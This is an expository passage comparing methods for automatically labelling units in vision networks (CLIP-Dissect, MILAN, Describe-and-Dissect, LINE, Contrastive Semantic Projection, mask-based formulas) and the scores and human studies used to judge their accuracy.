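Network dissection checks where in an image a unit is active. CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map and compares the result with a description of the whole image, so it does not use location. If a unit is active on the lamps in bedrooms, both "lamp" and "bedroom" may fit its top images. The IoU score would be higher for "lamp", because the unit is inactive on most of each bedroom.

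The average also doesn't show how activity is spread across the map. On a 13×13 map, a value of 16.9 at one position and zero elsewhere gives an average of 0.1, as does a value of 0.1 everywhere. A unit that responds strongly to something small can therefore have the same average as one that responds weakly to the whole picture. Users can replace the average with the map's highest value, as Oikarinen and Weng did in one test of early layers, but this doesn't show what was at that position.

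Early layers suffer most, because colors and patterns often come with particular objects. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng found these errors:

| Unit | CLIP-Dissect label | What the unit probably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | underwater | blue |
| 28 | zebra | stripes |
| 24 | a label unrelated to the background | white background |

People who described unit 16 also made the "underwater" mistake. Other labels in these layers were accurate, including several for colors and one for text, so the method can often infer a local pattern without knowing its position.

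There is no direct equivalent of the 0.04 cut-off either. Oikarinen and Weng rated a sample of labels themselves, then chose the lowest SoftWPMI score at which the average rating was good enough. By this standard, 69.7% of units in a ResNet-18 and 77.8% in a ResNet-50 are interpretable. These percentages can't be compared with detector counts, because they depend on which labels Oikarinen and Weng accepted rather than on how much two regions overlap.

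CLIP's training also limits the method, and Oikarinen and Weng expect problems with specialized images, such as astronomical ones. The word list is easy to edit, but labels can only come from that list. The two researchers tried joining pairs of words to get more complex labels, with promising but inconsistent results.

### MILAN: training a model to write descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues developed MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which uses no list of concepts. It writes a phrase describing each unit, much as the workers did in the 2014 study.

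MILAN takes as input the 15 images that activate a unit most, each with a mask showing where the unit is active. The mask covers the top 1% of the unit's values, as in the 2020 version of network dissection. The masks keep the spatial information that CLIP-Dissect discards.

The program needs examples of how people describe such regions. Captions in existing collections each describe a single photograph, but a unit's description has to cover what regions of several photographs have in common. Hernandez and colleagues therefore built a new collection, MILANNOTATIONS, with about 20,000 units from seven networks. The networks include AlexNets, ResNet-152s, two image generators and a vision transformer. Three people described each unit, giving 60,000 descriptions.

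They trained two models on these descriptions. One is an image captioner that estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The other is a small language model that estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all. MILAN then works in two steps:

1. The captioner writes 50 likely descriptions of the unit's regions.
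2. The program ranks them and outputs the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

This has the same form as the CLIP-Dissect score, and the second term again penalizes vague answers. Without it, a phrase like "colorful objects" could score highest for many units because people write it often. But the term also penalizes common words like "the", and at full strength it produces ungrammatical phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to only 0.2.

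The resulting labels can be very specific. For example, "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" describes a position and a shape as well as a thing, which no entry in Broden could do.

MILAN's descriptions can be wrong, incomplete or vague. It labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes omitted the cupcakes. Sometimes it gives only a phrase such as "similar color patterns", or describes the surroundings instead of the marked regions. Using it on a very different kind of image, such as medical scans, would probably require new human descriptions. MILAN therefore needs some of the labelling work that CLIP-Dissect avoids, although people do it once and not for every new network.

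### Three labels for one car unit

Oikarinen and Weng published labels from all three methods for the same units. Unit 453 is in the last group of convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and unit 38 is in an early group of layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet-18, unit 453 | ResNet-50, unit 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | car | veined |
| CLIP-Dissect | chevrolet | snorkeling |
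| MILAN | vehicles | fluorescent blue and green objects |

Network dissection matches the most active regions of unit 453 to "car". Broden has no labels for makes of car, so the match cannot be more specific.

CLIP-Dissect searches a list of 20,000 words, including "chevrolet", for one that fits the whole images rather than the regions. If several units in the layer respond to cars, "car" fits the average unit fairly well, so the method lowers its score. This may be why a brand name scored higher.

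MILAN also uses the marked regions, but it learned to describe them from short descriptions that people wrote for many images. If the regions show cars along with a few vans or buses, a person would naturally write "vehicles", so MILAN may do the same.

All three labels could describe the same response at different levels of detail. Choosing between them would require testing the unit on images of other makes of car, then trucks and trains. If it responded just as strongly to a Toyota, "chevrolet" would be too narrow.

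The labels for unit 38 are harder to reconcile because they name a texture ("veined"), an activity ("snorkeling") and a color (MILAN's label). Snorkeling is almost certainly too complex a concept for such an early layer, but blue-green water would explain both that label and MILAN's. "Veined" is probably just the closest texture in Broden.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Large pretrained models soon made a custom-trained captioner unnecessary. Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, needs only the unit's activations on a set of unlabelled images and three ready-made models: one that describes images, one that writes text and one that generates images. It has three steps:

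1. Add cropped versions of the images to the set, cut around the places where the network is active, so that the set includes small details as well as whole scenes.
2. Describe the images that activate the unit most. A GPT language model then condenses these descriptions into a few candidate labels.
3. Generate new images of each candidate, run them through the network, and choose the candidate whose images activate the unit best.

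The output is a short phrase, such as "swimming shark". Unlike CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, this method tests a label before accepting it. If the top photographs all show sharks in blue water, the describing model might propose "shark" and "blue water". Testing the unit on new pictures of each can show which one it responds to.

However, the test can only choose among the candidates from the second step, so if none of them is right, the method still picks the best of them. Cropping may also make the labels worse. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that crops often show fragments that nobody could interpret, which leads to broad labels such as "various perched creatures". They doubt that cropping helps to label units at all, even in early layers, where small details matter most.

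### LINE: proposing and refining labels in a loop

Zaigrajew and colleagues' own method, LINE (April 2026), also tests labels on generated images, but it uses the results to propose better labels. It needs the unit's activations but not the network's weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, proposes the labels, and Stable Diffusion XL generates the images.

The program keeps a scoreboard of concepts. To start it, LINE measures the unit's response to 50 photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It puts the five best class names on the board, along with five random ones for variety. Then it repeats four steps, normally ten times:

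1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. The image generator makes five pictures of it, with varied lighting and camera angles.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the program records the unit's activations.
4. The concept goes on the scoreboard with its average activation as its score:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t} a$$

where $A_t$ is the set of activations for concept $t$. The program also scores the ten starting concepts on generated pictures, so that all scores are comparable. After the last round, the language model proposes one more concept to summarize the top three. The output is the concept with the highest score, plus the full history.

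Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the whole history for unit 1255 in the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The best concepts at the start were "pool table", "dumbbell" and "barbell":

| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
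| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 2, the language model proposed that the unit responds to flat surfaces with straight edges, but the low score ruled this out. In round 3, it proposed "weightlifting", based on what the gym equipment had in common, and this label scored far higher than anything on the original list. ImageNet has no class with that name, so a method limited to ImageNet's class names would have labelled the unit "pool table".

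The rest of the run is less impressive. Three of the ten proposals were already on the scoreboard, although the instructions forbid repeats. Once "weightlifting" was in the lead, the model kept trying variations on weights and bars and never followed up on pool tables, which had scored higher than dumbbells. The unit may respond to both weights and pool tables. A single winning label hides this, as it does in network dissection, but the run's history at least lets a reader notice it.

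The score can also be high when the label is wrong, because high average activation shows only that something in the generated pictures activates the unit. A generated picture of weightlifting, for example, is likely to show people and a gym as well as weights, and a unit in a scene network could be responding to the gym.

LINE depends on its starting list, though less than the earlier methods do. The winning label came from the language model for about 25% of units and from ImageNet's class names for the rest. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only a tenth of the class names, the language model's share rose to as much as 58%. A poor starting list can still mislead the search. For a unit that responds to graduation clothing, the images LINE found produced low activation, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a class name that could guide the search toward the right concept.

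The other failures come from the models LINE relies on. An image generator can't draw "weighted axis" clearly, so an abstract label may get a low score even if it is correct. Medical and satellite images are a problem for the same reason. Generating pictures also takes 88% of the computing time, so labelling a whole network is slow.

### FALCON and contrasting images

The images that activate a unit most may all share a feature that the unit doesn't respond to. If cats often sit in cardboard boxes, a box unit's top images may also show cats. To find out which feature activates the unit, researchers can generate images or look for existing ones that are similar but don't activate it, such as images of cats without boxes.

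The 2023 method FALCON introduced this idea to unit labelling. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), it uses CLIP to find words for a unit's top images and, separately, for similar images with low activation. It then deletes any word that appears in both sets. In the cat example, it deletes "cat" and keeps "box".

Deleting whole words is crude because a word may be partly right. FALCON found that only about 20% of units met its criteria for a clear description, so it mainly labels groups of units that are active together. The search for these groups uses several settings that depend on the network and the images.

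Contrastive Semantic Projection (Bouanani and colleagues, April 2026) labels single units using a CLIP model, a list of candidate labels and each unit's activations on a set of unlabelled images. In the main experiments, the candidate labels are the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

A model that can read images and text may also suggest candidate concepts. The researchers show it two grids of nine pictures, one of top images and one of contrasting images, and ask for three concepts that appear in all of the first and none of the second. For one feature, the top images showed women in various settings and the contrasting images showed mostly men. Given both grids, the model suggested concepts focused on women, whereas it had suggested more general labels about human activity from the top images alone. Across 200 features, adding the contrasting images also raised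 the number of different suggestions from 390 to 529 out of 600.

The program then chooses a label in four steps:

1. Find the 30 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each one, find the image that CLIP considers most similar among those that activate the unit less than its average.
3. Subtract what the two images share. If $\phi(x^+)$ is the CLIP position of the top image and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its partner, the result is

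$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\big(\phi(x^+)\cdot\phi(x^-)\big)\,\phi(x^-)$$

4. Add up the 30 results, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and choose the label whose CLIP position is most similar to the sum.

The number $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract, from nothing at 0 to the whole shared part at 1. Suppose that "box" and "cat" are perpendicular directions, and that a photograph of a cat in a box lies at 0.6 along "box" and 0.8 along "cat". Its partner is a cat without a box, at 0 and 1. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real images:

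| $\gamma$ | Score for "box" | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | box |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | box |

In a real case, the top images of one feature nearly all contained a spider, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs, and the projection method chose "spider web". Pictures of webs did activate the feature strongly. (This was a sparse autoencoder feature, which the method treats in the same way as a unit.)

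Subtraction can also remove too much. For an elephant feature, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar landscapes. Subtracting what they shared with the elephants removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the method produced the label "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

The problem is worse when all the images look alike. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the top and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} \approx 0.28$ times as long as the original. Small differences between the two photographs then determine the label, whether or not they affect the unit. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 worked better here too, but Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance.

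The method also assumes that the collection contains good contrasting images. If every cat in it sits in a box, no image can separate the two. CLIP both selects the contrasting images and scores the labels, so in both steps it may miss a difference that affects the unit's activation.

### Masks for any word

The methods based on whole images or short descriptions no longer measure overlap with a concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (November 2025) went back to IoU, but used masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model instead of human ones. Such a model combines segmentation with a CLIP-like link between images and text, so unlike the segmentation network in the 2020 version of dissection, it can mark the pixels for a word that was not among its training labels.

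The user supplies the images and a list of concepts, divided into sets such as objects, colors and parts. The method then has three steps:

1. The segmentation model, CAT-Seg, assigns every pixel the most likely concept from each set. A pixel on a bird can therefore be "sparrow" in one set, "brown" in another and "wing" in a third.
2. The program enlarges the unit's activation maps, as in network dissection, but divides the values into five ranges from low to high instead of keeping only the top ones. Each range gives its own mask.
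3. For each range, the program searches for the combination of up to three concepts with the highest IoU. It can join concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT.

The output for each range is a formula such as "(cat OR dog) AND brown". Mu and Andreas had extended network dissection to formulas of this kind in 2020, using human-annotated masks.

A formula can describe a unit with more than one meaning. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, including 2,000 on cats and 2,000 on dogs, and cats and dogs each cover 4,000 pixels in total. The IoU for "cat" or "dog" alone is 2,000/7,000, or 0.29. For the formula "cat OR dog", it is 4,000/9,000, or 0.44.

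Dividing the activations into ranges addresses another limitation of the original method, whose labels describe only the top 0.5% of values. The horse unit that became a brown unit with larger masks could get one formula for its high values and another for its moderate values. The formula for the lowest range is usually uninformative, though, because when nothing matches, the search still returns a common concept such as "building" or "person".

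Users can also correct the concept list after seeing the results. One unit in a scene network seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but ADE20K's list has neither, and the unit's formula contained "trade name" instead, with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search selected them and the score rose. The search leaves out an added concept that doesn't fit, so users can't simply impose the label they expect. But adding many concepts can still raise a score by luck, because each one is another chance of a good match.

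Most of the errors come from the segmentation. The model assigns each pixel one concept from each set, so an object missing from the list gets the name of something similar. It often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. Near-synonyms also cause problems. One unit got the label "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's masks, probably for the same kind of object. For the highest activations in a scene network, the formulas from the two kinds of mask shared only 56% of their concepts.

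Visual patterns remain difficult to label because segmentation models learn mainly to outline objects. La Rosa and Gilpin found units that seemed to respond to a repeated pattern for which neither kind of mask had a label. Adding a pattern's name to the list may not help, because the model also has to locate the pattern.

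## How accurate the newer labels are

The three labels for one car unit, "car", "chevrolet" and "vehicles", show why labelling methods are hard to compare. Nobody knows the true description of a hidden unit, so researchers have to choose a score to judge the labels by. But each method already picks the label that does best on its own score. Network dissection uses IoU, LINE uses the unit's average activation on generated pictures, and INVERT, a 2023 method, uses how well the unit separates images of the named class from all others. A comparison on any one of these scores favors the method built around it.

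La Rosa and Gilpin did not test CLIP-based labelling methods, because those methods ignore location and there is no agreed way to compare them with methods that use it.

Each unit in a network's final layer has one intended meaning, which people chose and named in advance. Training pushes the "heron" output unit to respond to herons, so "heron" should be the right label. A hidden unit may respond to two unrelated things, or to something without a name, so a labelling method that does well on output units could still do badly on hidden ones.

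### A dog unit with two wrong labels

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 1,600 of animals. Of these, 400 show dogs, and 40 of the dogs are poodles. A unit is active on every dog and on nothing else. "Animal" is then too general a label and "poodle" too specific:

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that activate the unit | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
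| dog | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| poodle | 10% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

A person who checks only the unit's top images sees only dogs. That person would accept the label "animal", since every dog is an animal, but reject "poodle", since only about one in ten of the dogs is a poodle. The check can't show that "animal" is too broad because it never includes the cats and horses that leave the unit inactive. It could also fail to show that "poodle" is too narrow if poodles activated the unit more strongly than other dogs, since the top 15 images might then all be poodles.

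Tests on generated pictures have the opposite weakness. Every generated poodle activates the unit, so "poodle" looks perfect, while many of the generated animals don't activate it. AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, has the same bias. The AUC for "poodle" is 0.98 because the 360 other dogs are a small part of the 9,960 images without poodles.

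IoU and correlation detect both errors because they are computed over all the images in the collection. The human checks of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect used only the top images, as the 2017 check of network dissection did, so raters could have accepted labels like "animal".

### Adding and removing correct labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used these two errors to test the scores. They started with a concept that describes a unit well. In one test they deleted half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too specific. In the other they doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones at random, which makes it too general. A good score should fall in both tests.

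They tried 18 scores on vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives the results for real units:

| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Share of top images that fit | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
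| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |

MAD is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on images without the concept. Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed.

Most failures come from rare concepts. If 200 of the 400 dogs in the example lose their labels, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, but AUC only drops to 0.99. If there were only 10 dogs and 5 lost their labels, IoU would still drop to 0.5, but AUC would stay above 0.999.

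Network dissection's score, IoU, therefore holds up better than those of many of its successors. But passing is only a minimum requirement, and IoU did less well in a second experiment on units with known concepts, such as output units. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the share of fitting top images 0.67.

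They think IoU loses information by dividing activations into "active" and "inactive", and that no single threshold suits every unit. In their experiment, they chose the threshold that worked best on a small sample of units. Network dissection uses the top 0.5% of activations for every unit, so it might do worse than 0.81.

### A crowdsourced study beyond the top images

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used correlation, since it did best, to compare labelling methods using human judgments. A smaller version of the study came out in 2025 as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 images, and selected those that showed the concept. The score is the correlation between their judgments and the unit's activations.

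Each rating cost $0.004. With three raters for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, a single label would cost $600 to test, so the researchers had to use far fewer images. A random sample wouldn't work, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and a random 180 would usually include none from a given class. They instead chose image $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_S(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

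where $p$ gives every image the same chance. The other part, $q_S$, favors images that contribute most to the correlation, according to the unit's activation and a guess from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, about whether the concept is present. To avoid bias, they weighted each image by $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts for a fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

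The second problem was that about 23% of the ratings were wrong. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, one rater with that error rate would correctly select 77 of them and wrongly select 2,277 others. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a concept was present. If they assumed a 5% chance before seeing any ratings, three votes out of three raised it to 66%, but two out of three raised it only to 15%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. A second version replaced the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

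The two techniques together cut the cost for 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. Five methods each labelled 100 units in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Every label had 180 images and three raters per image.

Network dissection was not among the five. The researchers had first run an automatic comparison, with SigLIP in place of the raters, and kept only the best methods. Two of the methods are new here. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, though here it could use only one. MAIA is a language model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit. The last two columns average the results for the two networks:

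| Method | Automatic, ResNet-50 | Automatic, ViT-B/16 | People and SigLIP | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Network dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
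| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers attribute this to it being the only method in the human study designed to fit a unit's whole range of activations, not just the highest.

The lead of Linear Explanations is less certain because SigLIP was used in both choosing and scoring its labels. When only people's ratings were counted, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network. The group that ran the human study also developed three of the five methods it compared: Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect.

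The methods that write free descriptions did no better than the simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that MAIA would take about 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, while CLIP-Dissect takes about five minutes. The researchers think that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focus too much on top images, which makes their labels too specific, and that the labels' quality varies more from unit to unit. MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as a label.

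All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.213 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a unit's activations. Rater error is part of the reason, since workers agreed with each other much less than three of the researchers did on a similar task. Many units also have no single meaning, such as one in the ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few transformer units were much clearer, including one for mountain goats with a correlation above 0.5.

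Network dissection's results need particular caution. Broden has few of the animal species that ImageNet networks learn to recognize. The transformer units had no activation maps, so the researchers copied each unit's single value to every position, which removes the spatial information the method depends on. The score also ignores location, so a label does not score higher for matching the exact region where a unit is active. The researchers acknowledge that network dissection might do better on early layers or on networks trained on Places365.

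### Comparisons in the LINE and Contrastive Semantic Projection papers

The inventors of two newer methods also ran comparisons, and each group's own method came out well. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on 100 units in each of six networks: four ResNets, a ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. AUC and MAD use generated pictures of the label, while correlation uses real images, with SigLIP judging how well each one fits:

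| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation, all six networks | Correlation, four ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

LINE's large lead is on AUC and MAD, but Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that both metrics fail the tests with changed labels. LINE also uses the benchmark's image generator to search for labels. When they gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'.

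They added correlation to address these concerns, and LINE ranked first overall. However, a bug in the code for Describe-and-Dissect affected its results on the two transformers. On the four ResNets alone, its average is level with LINE's. Describe-and-Dissect did better on both networks trained on Places365, and LINE did better on both trained on ImageNet.

Bouanani and colleagues compared Contrastive Semantic Projection with three other methods. One was SemanticLens, which is roughly the same method without the contrasting images. They used 200 units from each of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, and 200 features from each of two sparse autoencoders. All methods chose from the same list of labels. The first column shows how strongly the unit responded to generated pictures of its label, as a share of its highest activation on real images:

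| Method | Response to generated pictures | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 41% | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 37% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.81 | 0.233 |

Which method does best again depends on the score. Contrastive Semantic Projection finds labels whose pictures activate a unit strongly, while Linear Explanations does best on correlation, which is close to what it optimizes. For one ResNet-50 unit, Contrastive Semantic Projection gave the label "thatch palm" and Linear Explanations gave "palm". Generated pictures of thatch palms activated the unit more than those of palms, but that could also happen if the unit responded to palms in general and "thatch palm" was too narrow.

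Correlations from different papers aren't comparable either. For CLIP-Dissect's labels on the last group of layers in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, *Beyond Top Activations* reports 0.190 and Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033, although both used SigLIP. CLIP-Dissect also scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect on this network in the first study but lower in the second.

### More accurate or more detailed

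A wider vocabulary can make labels more accurate if the old list lacks the right concept. The clearest evidence comes from skin lesions, where Bouanani and colleagues started with only eight diagnoses as possible labels. Adding descriptions that a language model proposed from top and contrasting images raised the correlation by an average of 35% across the methods. On everyday photographs, where the original list already had thousands of class names, similar additions raised the response to generated pictures by about 10% but barely changed the correlation, which rose from 0.237 to 0.251 for CLIP-Dissect.

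La Rosa and Gilpin found similar results for methods based on masks. They labelled 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the same list of concepts with human masks and with masks from an open-vocabulary model. The average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's for the highest range of activations, and 0.219 and 0.212 for the lowest. Each score depends on its own masks, so these small differences don't show which labels are more accurate, but the open-vocabulary model evidently isn't a large improvement when the list of concepts stays the same.

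Allowing several concepts per unit may improve accuracy more than a larger vocabulary does. In the automatic comparison on ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.241 with one concept per unit and 0.377 with an average of almost five. The choice of concepts and the method of fitting them also matter, since formulas of up to three Broden concepts scored only 0.140, compared with 0.124 for network dissection's single labels.

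The newer labels are probably more accurate than network dissection's for late layers of ImageNet networks, because Broden lacks many of the relevant animals. But Linear Explanations, the best method in the human study, chooses from a fixed list, as network dissection does, and the methods that write the most detailed descriptions did worse. For scene networks, which Broden suits much better, these studies show that open-vocabulary labels can be more detailed than network dissection's, but not that they are more accurate.
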